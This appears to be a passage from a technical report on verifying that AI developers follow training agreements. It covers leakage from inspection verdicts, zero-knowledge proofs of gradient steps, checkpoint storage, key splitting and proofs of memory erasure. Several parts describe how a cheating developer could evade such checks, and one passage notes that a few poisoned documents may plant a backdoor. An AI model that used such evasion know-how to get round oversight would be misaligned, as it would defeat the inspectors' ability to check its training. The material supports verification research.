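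A verdict's timing can carry more information than the verdict itself. If the verdict could arrive at any second of a 20-hour period, its timing could carry 16 bits. Releasing every verdict at a fixed time prevents this but makes the inspector wait. Rowstron suggests that every answer could take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours, whereas the longest of Rowstron's 21 test audits took 85 minutes.

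### How many faults to allow

Cankaya wants a limit on faults because an inspector's machine could signal by failing on purpose, and counts one bit per deliberate fault. But the machine can also choose which checks to spoil, so a few faults can carry more than one bit each. If it may spoil up to f of n checks, the number of possible patterns is

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,f)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i checks from n. The base-2 logarithm of this total gives the maximum leak in bits.

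A strict limit reduces the leak, but honest machines will exceed it more often. The table assumes that each of 100 checks has an independent 2 percent chance of an accidental fault.

| Faults allowed in 100 checks | Maximum leak | Chance that honest machines exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 bits | 14% |
| 5 | 26 bits | 2% |
| 10 | 44 bits | Less than 0.01% |

A limit of five seems reasonable because 26 bits are too few to describe a training method. But an inspector could use those bits to learn the answers to 26 yes-or-no questions prepared in advance, without the developer ever seeing the questions. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from faults and repeated checks would be acceptable.

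### What a failed check leads to

The largest disclosures would probably come after a failure. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly intrusive responses to unclear evidence. The inspector could ask for an explanation, check more of the suspicious area, or have the tests report more detail. More people could then examine the records, starting with the developer's own employees and perhaps ending with inspectors reading the code. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that letting inspectors read the code would break confidentiality, and that even a few kilobytes of test output might reveal algorithms.

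Suppose a facility runs 1,000 checks on an honest developer, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and each investigation of an alarm reveals 10 kilobytes. On average, the checks will produce one false alarm, and investigating it will disclose 80,000 bits, which is 80 times the 1,000 bits that the verdicts could reveal at most. An inspector who wanted secrets might therefore learn more by provoking an unclear failure than by choosing checks whose verdicts reveal the most.

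Rules that require judgment would make this easier. Rowstron ran the prototype twice on the same 21 published codebases, first with the matching research papers and then with the wrong ones. Eighteen of its answers about the completeness and quality of the code changed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses software that flags forbidden uses of a finished model, and warns that the flagged cases may be difficult to verify without leaking sensitive information.

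The early steps should therefore reveal as little as possible. Repeating a replay reveals one more bit. Rowstron's prototype also produces a full record of the AI's reasoning, encrypted so that only the developer can read it. An honest developer could use the record to find the mistake and decide how much to show the inspector. A guilty one would refuse to decrypt it, so the agreement would need a rule for that case. The inspector could also demand that the developer switch off its computers during the investigation. This gives away no secrets, but Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases because of the cost.

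### Letting the developer review the tests

Developers have good reason to read the inspector's test programs before running them. A program presented as a test of hacking ability could contain a line that returns "fail" whenever a particular weight is positive. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting what the programs can do, for example by letting them run the model but not read individual weights. The software that enforces the restrictions needs checking too. In an early trial on its own code, Rowstron's AI auditor found that the software did not yet have the limit on questions described in the draft paper.

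A developer who knows the tests can prepare for them. If a program searches for certain words, the developer can disguise forbidden data by using other words. Inspectors can partly avoid this by applying new tests to old transcripts, because the developer can review the tests but can no longer change the transcripts to pass them. Each test works this way only once, because the developer can prepare for it in the next run. Inspectors would have to keep writing new tests, or keep some secret and accept that developers would trust them less.

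A refusal can also reveal information. If a developer objects to a question about a book only when it has trained on that book, inspectors can infer from the objection that the book was in the training data. The reviewers should therefore judge questions by agreed criteria, preferably without knowing the answers.

### Combining answers and adding noise

The facility could reveal less by running many checks and releasing one combined result. Catching very rare misreporting takes about 3,000 checks. Separate verdicts could reveal up to 3,000 bits, while a single "all passed" or "not all passed" result reveals at most one. But if checks of honest reports failed 0.1 percent of the time, an honest developer would have a 95 percent chance of failing the combined test. Combining results therefore works well only when replay is exact or nearly so. It also means inspectors don't learn of a violation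 until the whole group of checks is finished.

Adding random errors to the verdicts would be a poor way to limit what they leak. If the facility reversed a quarter of its answers at random, each answer could carry at most 0.19 bits. But honest developers would then appear to fail many checks, so the inspector would need about 680 checks instead of 22 to have a 90 percent chance of catching a developer who faked a tenth of the segments. Even then, the inspector would wrongly accuse an honest developer 5 percent of the time. The 680 answers could carry about 130 bits in total, compared with 22 bits for the 22 exact answers.

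Noise is more useful for questions about the data as a whole. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that requires any answer to be almost equally likely whether or not the data include one particular document. To meet it, the facility could add a random error, typically about ten documents, to each count. If the noise is chosen suitably, adding or removing one document would change the probability of any answer by at most about 11 percent. About 24 million of OPEN-1B's 300 million documents were code, so an error of ten would make no practical difference to a rule about the share of code.

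This protection weakens with every question. After 40 questions, one document could change the probability of a particular set of answers by a factor of up to 55, so the facility would still need to limit the questions or add more noise. Answers with an error of ten documents would also reveal a licensed collection of 10,000. That error could, however, hide a handful of poisoned documents, which may be all a developer needs to plant a backdoor.

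## Can a run be checked without the inspector's machines handling the secrets?

A developer has less to fear from an inspection if the inspector's machines never receive the weights, data or code. This isn't possible in a replay room that contains an inspector's cluster. But the developer could replay the run on its own machines while the inspector checks hashes, file sizes and computing time from outside. Or it could produce a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets the inspector verify that a statement about the run is true without learning anything else. Replay on the developer's machines takes fairly little computation but allows only crude checks. Proofs could allow detailed checks, but they still take far too much computation for a frontier training run.

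### Replay on the developer's machines

The inspector can't trust a verdict from the developer's own machine, so it must rely on measurements taken outside that machine. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests placing the developer's machine in an enclosure that the inspector controls. The inspector could then know the hashes of everything that went in and came out, how many chips were inside and how long they ran. If only the declared input went in, and the output matches a hash recorded during the original work, the machine probably computed that output from that input.

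Reuter and colleagues would use such measurements to show that a data center is only running finished models. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), they define a property that ordinary use of a model has and frontier training lacks. The developer first commits to a fixed set of files, which contains the model and the code that runs it. The data center's work is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into pairs of inputs x and outputs y that satisfy

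size(x) ≤ a, size(y) ≤ b, computation(x → y) ≤ c

where a, b and c are agreed limits and the developer can reproduce each y from x and the fixed files alone.

A request of a million tokens takes up only about 2 MB, so the limits can be tight. Training on a trillion tokens, a small run by frontier standards, needs at least a million times as much data and computation as one such request. A developer could split the training into steps the size of a request, but each step needs the latest weights and optimizer state, which count as input because they keep changing. For a trillion-weight model, they take up 14 TB, seven million times as much as the request.

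Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their test during a frontier training run, even if it used training algorithms designed to evade the test. The agreement would also have to limit how often the developer can replace the fixed files. Otherwise the developer could save each new version of the weights in those files and keep training.

A declared training run would break these limits, so inspectors would need a different test. They could set larger limits and confirm that some small program turned one 14 TB checkpoint and 4 GB of batches into the next checkpoint. The program and batches would be too small to contain the next checkpoint, so this would be good evidence that the machine did real work. Counting the chips and hours would also help enforce a cap on total computation. But inspectors couldn't tell whether the batches contained code for cyberattacks or whether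 the program used reinforcement learning. The program might even ignore the batches and train on text it generated itself.

### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Such a proof must always let an honest developer convince the inspector, give a dishonest one only a negligible chance of proving something false, and reveal nothing to the inspector except that the statement is true.

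In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical method for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design. The inspector needs to confirm that a container holds the same kind of warhead as a reference weapon that both sides accept as real. The host sends neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count how many arrive. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the number of counts that should bring it to an agreed total.

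Suppose the total is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 1,200 neutrons reach a certain detector. The host preloads that detector with 3,800 counts. With a real warhead, this detector and all the others should finish at about 5,000, producing a blank picture. A fake that let 1,500 neutrons through would bring the detector to 5,300. That is 300 too many, well outside the normal random variation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000).

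The host could try to preload counts that fit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. A set made for the fake has a 50 percent chance of ending up behind the reference weapon, where it would give the wrong total. After five rounds, a cheating host would have a 3 percent chance of escaping detection.

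The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

### The statement for one gradient step

For AI training, the proof can be purely mathematical. The developer computes it on its own machines and sends it as a file, which the inspector can check on any computer. The check takes much less computation than repeating the training.

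Let S_t be the weights and optimizer state after step t, and let B_t be the next batch. The inspector already has the hashes h_t and h_(t+1) of the two states, and a commitment d to the training data. The developer proves that it knows S_t, S_(t+1) and B_t such that

H(S_t) = h_t and H(S_(t+1)) = h_(t+1)

B_t is batch t of the data committed to in d

S_(t+1) = Step(S_t, B_t)

where H is the hash function and Step is one complete gradient step.

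The proof for the next step starts from h_(t+1), so the proofs form a chain. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to fold such a chain into a single proof, which can also show that the developer kept to quotas on different kinds of data. Inspectors could then enforce a rule about the data without reading any of it. They can't do this if they only watch the developer's replay from outside.

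Another kind of proof takes less computation. It shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, without checking the individual training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. But such a proof reveals little about how the developer trained the model, so an auditor could use it to enforce a limit on capabilities but not on data or methods.

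*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system of this less demanding kind, which keeps the weights secret but makes the architecture and training objective public. Most existing systems also reveal the architecture. Revealing such details to protect the weights is a bad choice for a developer whose most valuable secret is a few kilobytes long, because weights are easier to protect in a sealed room than a secret that small.

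### What proofs cost

Proof systems add computationally heavy cryptography to every elementary operation, so producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computing as the original computation (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*). For training, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate of about 500,000 times as much.

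The table gives some of the larger results. The first three come from a review in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The last uses the speed reported in *Sable* (2026), which describes a proof system from November.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | One use of a model | 81 million weights | About 1 hour |
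| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of text through a model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | One pass of 1,000 tokens through a model | 32 billion | About 15–24 seconds |

Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it ran on a better GPU. A GPU performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would take about 0.16 seconds to run the same 1,000 tokens through the model, so the proof takes roughly 100 to 150 times as long as the run itself. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but its paper cites another system, FlashProve, that does and runs at a similar speed on passages of 1,024 tokens.

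Other researchers save time by checking only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a sample of a model's layers and reports one run on a model with 70 billion weights. Anchuri and colleagues check a few random paths through the network, which cuts the developer's work from minutes to milliseconds. But the developer must reveal the values along those paths, so this protocol isn't zero-knowledge.

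All these figures are for finished models or for fine-tuning a small add-on. For training a whole network, the review cites only zkDL, a 2023 system for image-recognition networks with tens of millions of weights.

### Can random sampling make proofs affordable?

In experiments on tiny models in 2026, proving that a token came from a committed model took over a million times as long as running the model. The experimenter argued that this could still be practical if inspectors checked tokens at random. A data center that used 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs could prove one token in a billion. A cheating developer could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before an inspector caught one, enough to smuggle out only a few gigabytes.

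The experimenter later raised this estimate to tens of terabytes, because a model also produces about 30 KB of intermediate results with each token, and these could carry hidden data too. Tens of terabytes is enough to hold the entire training state of a trillion-weight model, so inspectors would probably want to check more often.

Another objection concerns long conversations. If each proof has to cover every earlier token as well as the new one, the proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation in a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The developer might avoid this by committing to the intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so that each proof covers only the newest token. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, recent systems can also prove a whole generated sequence at once. The objection matters less for ordinary training, because the model processes all the tokens of a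 training passage together.

Training consists of far fewer and larger pieces than text generation. A run may have a million steps, while a data center can generate trillions of tokens. If proving a step takes a million times as much computation as running it, proving 22 steps of a million-step run would take 22 times as much computation as the whole run. Inspectors would therefore have to sample something much smaller than a step.

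### Why rounding makes proofs harder

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. To test whether C = AB, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the claimed C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23), and A(Br) and Cr are both (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, as in Llama 3.1 405B, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than repeating the calculation.

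The shortcut, known as Freivalds' algorithm, needs exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, and the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders, so an honestly computed result can fail the check. Earlier proof systems avoid this problem by converting the model's numbers to a form of whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that these systems then prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

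Proofs that use whole-number arithmetic don't exactly match the original computation, which may be tolerable for a finished model. In experiments on tiny models, these proofs were about ten times as fast as exact ones, but the mismatch gave a dishonest developer enough choice over output tokens to hide about 0.3 bits per token. In training, the differences would accumulate from step to step, and the proved checkpoint would no longer match the real one. Developers could instead train with whole numbers from the start. OPEN-1B used them for most of its arithmetic, so a similar run might be easier to prove.

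### A blueprint for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking a random sample of individual numbers in the GPUs' own arithmetic. Before training, the developer hands over one hash that covers the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The developer arranges the hashes in Merkle trees, in which each hash covers the two below it. It can then prove that a number belongs to a committed set of a billion with a chain of 30 hashes.

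The inspector later picks a step and selects 4,605 random entries from the result of most of its matrix multiplications. The developer re-runs the step on its own GPUs and proves that each selected entry follows from the committed inputs, with the correct rounding. If 1 percent of a result's entries were wrong, the inspector would miss every error with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million were wrong, the inspector would miss every error more than 99 percent of the time.

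The proof program is public, but it reads the description of the procedure as a secret input, so the procedure stays private. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the inspector could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. The developer could still prove that it followed certain rules. For a cap on computation, each step's proof would add that step's operations to a running total and confirm that the total was below the limit. For a rule about data, the developer could prove that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the documents.

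They estimate that their design would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent, and hashing adds 0.5 to 1.5 percent. This total leaves out the cost of making the proofs, so it is misleading to describe it, as they do, as roughly five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate for proving training. By their numbers, a proof for one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. Proving 22 steps would take about 160,000 GPU-hours, which would still be affordable because it is 1.6 percent of the ten million they assume for the run.

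Nobody has built the system that the blueprint describes. The repeatability figures come from a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. One part of the gradient calculation slows down by 23 to 82 percent when the GPUs have to repeat it exactly, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Some ways of dividing a large model among GPUs would also need new software to avoid running much slower.

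Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months if work on thirteen open problems goes well. The riskiest problem is proving the gradient calculation for a complete language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic, which nobody has done. Their first target is a model with only a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

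The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading developers now rely on these techniques, so even a successful prototype would leave much of a frontier run unchecked.

Random sampling could also miss a single large deception. If a developer swapped in different weights at one step out of a million, 22 random checks would have a 0.002 percent chance of including that step. Shavit's idea of proving the distances between checkpoints could help, because the inspector could then look where the distance suddenly jumped.

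### Errors that let a false proof pass

A proof system turns a computation into a list of equations, called a circuit, that the secret values must satisfy. If the programmer leaves out an equation, a dishonest developer may be able to prove something false. For instance, if a circuit checks the division q = a/b only by confirming that q × b = a, any value of q passes when a and b are both zero.

This could matter in training because Adam divides one running average by the square root of another, and both are zero for a weight that has never received a gradient. Practical versions of Adam add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the circuit omitted the constant, the developer could set those weights to any value.

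In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in real proof systems and found that missing equations caused most of the errors in circuits. The inspector would have trouble noticing a missing equation during an inspection, because a false proof passes the same check as a true one and the values behind it are secret. Both sides would need to examine the circuit for months beforehand, and having two teams write separate versions might help.

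The developer also has to trust the software that produces the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a combined proof of about 200 KB, large enough to hide many descriptions of training methods. Proofs normally contain random numbers, and malicious software could replace some of them with encrypted secrets. The developer should therefore write or compile this software itself.

### Tying the proof to the real run

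A valid proof could describe a different, harmless run, just as a consistent transcript could, so inspectors need the same independent record for a proof as for a replay. With the traffic-hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues designed, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a test at the start of the run. After the developer has committed to its data, the inspector picks random examples, and the developer must train on them for one step and prove the result. The developer can't prepare this step in advance, but the test covers only the beginning of the run.

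For later steps, the proof has to connect the numbers in the calculation to the bytes on the cables, which is another of the thirteen open problems. The software that moves data between GPUs splits it up and sends partial sums, in a format that changes with the settings. The taps also can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same server.

Hardware faults would complicate this further. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips silently corrupt a result once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. Developers couldn't prove a step that contained one of these errors, even if they had run it honestly, and they could pass off a deliberate change as a hardware fault.

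Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup that could replace the sealed replay room if they become good enough. Both methods can start from the same recorded hashes, so inspectors could use a replay room now and demand proofs of the same run years later. A developer that had cheated the replay check would then have to defeat the proof system too. But an honest developer could provide the proofs only if it had kept the original checkpoints, data and code, or could recreate them exactly.

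## What happens to the copies after the replay?

The inspector needs the developer to keep its stored checkpoints until someone asks for them, but the developer needs the copies in the replay room erased once the inspection is over. For example, suppose a developer trains a trillion-weight model on 10,000 chips for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. The checkpoint from hour 1,200 might sit in storage for months, then be loaded onto hundreds of processors in an afternoon if the inspector draws the segment that follows it.

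### How much the developer has to store

Shavit and Cankaya both leave the files with the developer and give the inspector only hashes. The storage needed is

storage = (length of run / time between checkpoints) × checkpoint size × copies

The example run produces 2,160 checkpoints of 14 TB each, which take up about 30 petabytes, or 60 petabytes with one backup. Five trillion tokens of training data would add only 20 TB. At €500 for a 28 TB drive, storing two copies of everything would cost about €1.1 million.

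Drives for two copies of one checkpoint cost about €500. The hour of training between two checkpoints uses 10,000 chip-hours, which cost about $20,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. Storage therefore adds roughly 3 percent to the cost of computing. Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes would make each segment faster to replay but raise the added cost to about 17 percent. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent. Developers could reduce the cost by reusing the drives for later runs.

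The backup is necessary because under Cankaya's design, a developer fails outright if a requested file is missing. If broken drives destroyed 1 percent of the checkpoints, and the inspector checked 22 segments with two checkpoints each, an honest developer without backups would have about a 36 percent chance of failing. A more forgiving rule would let a cheating developer claim that drives had failed wherever its records were false.

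### How long to keep it

For sensitive data such as medical records or classified intelligence, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypted local storage and a short retention period, perhaps days, especially if the inspector finds no discrepancies. If the developer keeps training transcripts for years, inspectors can apply new tests or demand cryptographic proofs that don't exist yet, but thieves also have more time to steal the transcripts.

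Baker and colleagues also suggest that the inspector could choose at random from the hashes, without seeing the data, and the developer would store only the chosen items. In the example run, the inspector might draw 1 percent of the segments each week, or 22 in total. The developer would keep about 44 checkpoints for these segments, which take up 0.6 petabytes, and could delete the rest. The inspector would still have a 90 percent chance of catching a developer who had faked a tenth of the run.

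However, a developer who deleted the rest could not settle a dispute by replaying the neighboring segments. A cheating developer would also learn each week which of its false records could never be checked. It seems better to keep everything until the inspection and any disputes are over, then keep only a random sample for later tests.

### Who holds the files and the keys

The developer could instead give encrypted copies to a third party, an arrangement called escrow. Or it could keep the encrypted files and split the key, so that several parties have to cooperate to open them.

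| Arrangement | Loss or withholding | Theft | Seizure by a host state | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps files and key | Developer can refuse, but then fails the check | No new target | The developer's government can block access | Developer and its government can destroy evidence together |
| Third party holds encrypted files | Agent can lose them, or the developer can deposit junk | The agent becomes a second target | The agent's government can take the files | Agent can give the files to the inspector |
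| Any two of three parties can rebuild the key | Two parties must lose or withhold their shares | Thief needs two shares and the files | Works if two parties are within the state's reach | Any two parties can open the files |

Escrow agents have trouble detecting junk because they can't read what they hold. An agent can confirm that an encrypted file hasn't changed, but not that it contains the declared checkpoint. The US government had a related problem with its Clipper chip of 1993, which was meant to let officials decrypt phone calls with keys held by two agencies. In 1994, Matt Blaze showed that users could attach false key information that passed the chip's check.

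Splitting a key usually relies on a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To split the key 42 among three parties, the developer picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates points on the line

f(x) = 42 + 17x

The developer gets f(1) = 59, the inspector gets f(2) = 76 and a third party gets f(3) = 93. Any two of them can recover the line. From 59 and 93, for example, the slope is (93 − 59)/2 = 17, and the key is 59 − 17 = 42. Real systems use very large numbers and start again from zero after reaching a fixed prime, so one share alone fits every possible key equally well.

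If each party had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its share, a thief would have about a 0.7 percent chance of getting two. But the inspector already has one share, so a dishonest inspector needs to corrupt only the third party, which raises the risk to 5 percent. Giving shares to three neutral parties instead of one, and requiring three of the five shares, would reduce that risk to about 0.7 percent. The developer should also use a separate key for each checkpoint, so that opening one doesn't open the others.

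Escrow and split keys are mainly useful if a developer refuses to cooperate, goes bankrupt or belongs to a state that leaves the agreement. In those cases, the other parties would have to open the files without the developer's controls on what leaves the replay room. Escrow also breaks Cankaya's rule against taking confidential data off the site. For most inspections, it is probably better to let the developer keep everything and treat a refusal as a failed check. This gives the inspector less evidence if the agreement collapses, but it doesn't create another place from which to steal a model.

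### From storage to the replay room

The checkpoint from hour 1,200 might travel as follows:

1. Each GPU copies its share of the weights and optimizer state to its server's main memory, and the servers send the shares to the developer's storage.
2. The developer hashes the complete checkpoint, sends the inspector the hash, encrypts the file and writes two copies to separate drives.
3. Months later, the inspector draws the next segment. The developer decrypts the checkpoint at the edge of the replay room, and optical splitters deliver it to the three clusters.
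4. In each cluster, the file passes through network equipment and main memory into the GPUs.
5. The training steps overwrite the weights in the GPUs, but earlier copies may remain in main memory.
6. After the verdict, technicians from both sides erase the machines, check each serial number against the list of equipment that entered the room, and sign a record.

Decrypting the file before it reaches the splitters keeps the key, which would be easy to leak, out of the inspector's cluster.

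An approximate replay also needs the declared end checkpoint for comparison, so the room could hold six 14 TB files at once. In an exact replay, the clusters could instead hash their own results and compare them with the hash the inspector already has, so the end checkpoint would never need to enter the room.

The file may also reach places nobody intended. An operating system can move some of the contents of main memory to disk when memory fills up. samdorey, writing for Amodo, had to deal with this when building a program to wipe memory, and lists the memory inside network switches as an unsolved problem.

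### What each method of destruction proves

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second revision of its widely used guidance on destroying data, Special Publication 800-88, in September 2025. The guidance describes three levels. Clearing a device prevents recovery with simple tools, purging it should prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, and destroying it also makes the device unusable. The revision leaves most instructions for particular devices to other standards. NIST also recommends a certificate that records the device, the method and the person responsible. But the guidance is mainly for organizations that want to erase their own data, which have little reason to lie on the certificate. In a replay room, each side would want stronger evidence than a certificate signed by the other.

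| Method | What the other side learns | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Working memory will soon be blank | Data on disks and in flash chips |
| Deleting the encryption key | Almost nothing, because someone may have copied the key | The encrypted files |
| Overwriting | The machine reports that it wrote new data | Data in a drive's spare areas |
| Physical destruction | This device is gone | Copies on other devices |
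| Proof of secure erasure | Nearly all of the known memory held new data | Data in memory that the wipe can't reach |

Cutting the power is a simple way to erase copies in working memory, and both sides can watch. The data normally fades within seconds or minutes, but cold slows this down. In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues cooled memory modules to about −50°C and found that less than 1 percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. To stop anyone from preserving data this way, guards could leave the machines at room temperature for an hour and keep everyone away from them.

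Deleting the encryption key makes the 60 petabytes in the developer's own archive unreadable almost instantly. It also works for broken drives that can no longer accept commands. It doesn't help with the replay machines, which hold unencrypted weights.

Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives, because the drive may write the new data to a different location and leave the old data in place. Built-in erase commands can fail too. In 2011, Michael Wei and colleagues found a drive that reported a successful erasure while all its data remained intact.

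Shredding avoids the need to trust the drive, but the pieces have to be very small. The US National Security Agency calls for particles of about 2 mm. Recent flash chips store around 20 gigabits per square millimeter, so even a fragment that size could hold about 10 GB. Reading that data would be extremely difficult, and if the developer had encrypted the drive from the start, the contents would be useless anyway.

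Destroying the inspector's whole cluster after every visit would cost about $3 million each time for a cluster of a hundred H200s, at roughly $30,000 each. A reliable wipe would let the two sides leave the machines under guard and reuse them.

### Making a machine prove that it is empty

A proof of secure erasure fills a machine's memory with new data, leaving no room for the old data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a simple version, in which the checking party sends as much random data as the machine can store and asks for it all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns everything correctly must have overwritten its memory, unless it stored some of the data elsewhere.

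In a replay room, the inspector could use such proofs before the replay to check that the GPUs don't already hold the expected answer, and the developer could use them afterward to check that the inspector's machines have kept nothing.

Sending the random data takes a long time. By samdorey's estimate, filling the 500 TB in a full rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo therefore uses a method from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, in which the machine generates the data from a short random seed. Each memory location n receives a label

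L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), ..., L(pₖ))

where H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are earlier locations. The checking party then asks for the labels at random locations and sets a time limit for each answer. A machine that has stored the label can return it at once, while one that has thrown the label away must first recalculate a long series of others.

The time limit has to be shorter than that recalculation. The processor in Amodo's test could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within the limit of one millisecond. samdorey chose a structure in which replacing a missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds. The margin is thin because a hidden chip only 1.6 times as fast could cheat. A shorter limit would widen the margin, and samdorey considers one millisecond generous because data center networks respond in microseconds.

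A second machine could also defeat the test by storing the labels and supplying them on request. Bursuc and colleagues proved that their protocols are secure even if the machine has outside help, provided that its connection to the helper is relatively slow, but connections inside a cluster are very fast. Cankaya estimates that fetching data takes one or two microseconds from another server and 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds from local memory, and knows of no demonstration that a tester on the network can tell the two apart. The two sides could unplug the cables between servers during the test, or wipe every machine at the same time so that none has spare memory to store another's labels.

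Random questions are much better at protecting weights than at protecting methods. If a machine keeps old data in 1 percent of its memory, 500 questions have a 99 percent chance of detecting it. But a 10-kilobyte description of a training method takes up less than a billionth of a cluster's 14 TB, and even a million questions would have only a 0.07 percent chance of finding it. The checking party could ask for every label, but would then have to calculate all of them itself.

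Some protocols also leave much of a device's memory untouched. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes one that saves computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

### Amodo's memory-wipe test

samdorey first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. The program wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory, along with the whole of an attached solid-state drive. The rest had to stay because the operating system and the wiping program were using it.

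Amodo then ran tests on a server with H200 GPUs. Generating the labels was the main difficulty, because the machine has to calculate many more than it keeps. Filling 130 GiB in one piece would have taken about 9 trillion hashes, roughly 2,000 times the number of labels stored, and more than 60 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces was much faster and led to the estimate of 43 minutes for the working memory of one GB200 unit. These figures are corrected, because the original post left out part of the security requirement.

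Disks were much slower. The team filled a 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second, but after about 12 GiB the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling the whole drive took an hour and 35 minutes. The estimate of more than 24 hours for a GB200 system comes from scaling this result to 15 TB, though writing to several drives in parallel might take less time. The plan sketched earlier for a replay visit allows 30 hours for erasure, and wiping the disks would take most of them.

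It is less clear how much memory would remain unwiped. One secondary account put it at more than 100 TB per rack, probably because it counted the disks, though its writer was unsure of having read the source correctly. samdorey thinks a stripped-down operating system should reduce this to less than 1 GiB, but hasn't yet worked out how to keep the GPU's own software that small. One gibibyte is a negligible part of a large model, but it could hold about 100,000 descriptions of methods at 10 kilobytes each.

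### Copies that nobody knows about

Erasing a known device does not show that every copy is gone. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the replay machines could not reveal whether someone had already carried a copy out or leaked part of it during the replay. The developer therefore has to prevent copies from leaving.

Machines without disks are easier to wipe. Shavit's neutral cluster would have no disks, and the developer could stream the files in from drives outside the room. The servers could load their operating system over the network, as the Raspberry Pi did. The wipe could then take less than an hour instead of more than a day, and cutting the power afterward would clear the memory the wiping program had been using.

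Even a diskless server has small flash chips that store startup software for its motherboard, GPUs and network cards. Many hold several megabytes, which is enough to store a training method. Technicians could compare the chips' contents with a known copy before and after the replay, using a separate reader because a sabotaged chip might return false data. They could also remove and destroy the chips, which would be cheaper than destroying the GPUs.

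Controlling the exits provides evidence about whether copies have left. The traffic-hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues designed would provide it for a data center's cables, and the developer's checks on outgoing messages provide it for the replay room. Guards can check equipment by confirming that every drive, memory module and spare part that entered is still there or that both sides saw it destroyed. If those records are complete, the developer has good reason to believe that no copy left by cable or through the door. The records don't cover radio signals or what an inspector remembers.

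The inspector would face the same limit if an agreement required a developer to destroy a forbidden model. The developer could wipe every declared machine and pass every test while keeping a copy on a few drives at another site. The inspector could check only that the declared data centers were no longer running the model.

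## Does the law let developers show their data and weights to inspectors?

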